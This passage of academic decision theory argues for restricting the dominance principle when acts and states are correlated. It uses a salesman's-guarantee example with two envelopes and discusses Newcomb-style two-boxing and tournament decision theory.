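A theorist can restrict a single principle instead of a whole theory. Dominance reasoning is the natural candidate, because it misleads the student with an exam but is safe under act-state independence. The theorist can specify how much correlation between acts and states is allowed. An act that is better than another by at least m in every state also has the higher evidential value whenever m is greater than 2δR. Refusing the salesman's guarantee is better by $500 in every state, so the customer can use dominance against his first envelope, but not in this way against the second, where 2δR may be as high as $2,000.

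This approach treats dominance much as Schmidtz and Wright treat rules of choice in general, as something to use after checking that it suits the case. One advantage is that when dominance is unavailable, the agent may still have another principle to use. The approach need not favour one-boxers. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle, on which the usual case for two-boxing depends, is false. They still recommend taking both boxes, on the basis of a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

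But the agent needs some way to choose between principles when they conflict. A complete rule for doing so would be a general decision theory, which is one reason theorists keep proposing such theories. *Tournament decision theory*, for example, proposes one that aims to keep what is attractive in the causal view and avoid the most worrying objections to it. Limiting dominance is still better than limiting the whole theory, because the customer keeps sound advice about the first envelope even if no one ever finds a complete rule. For the second envelope, she has to decide whether evidence that she cannot affect should count.
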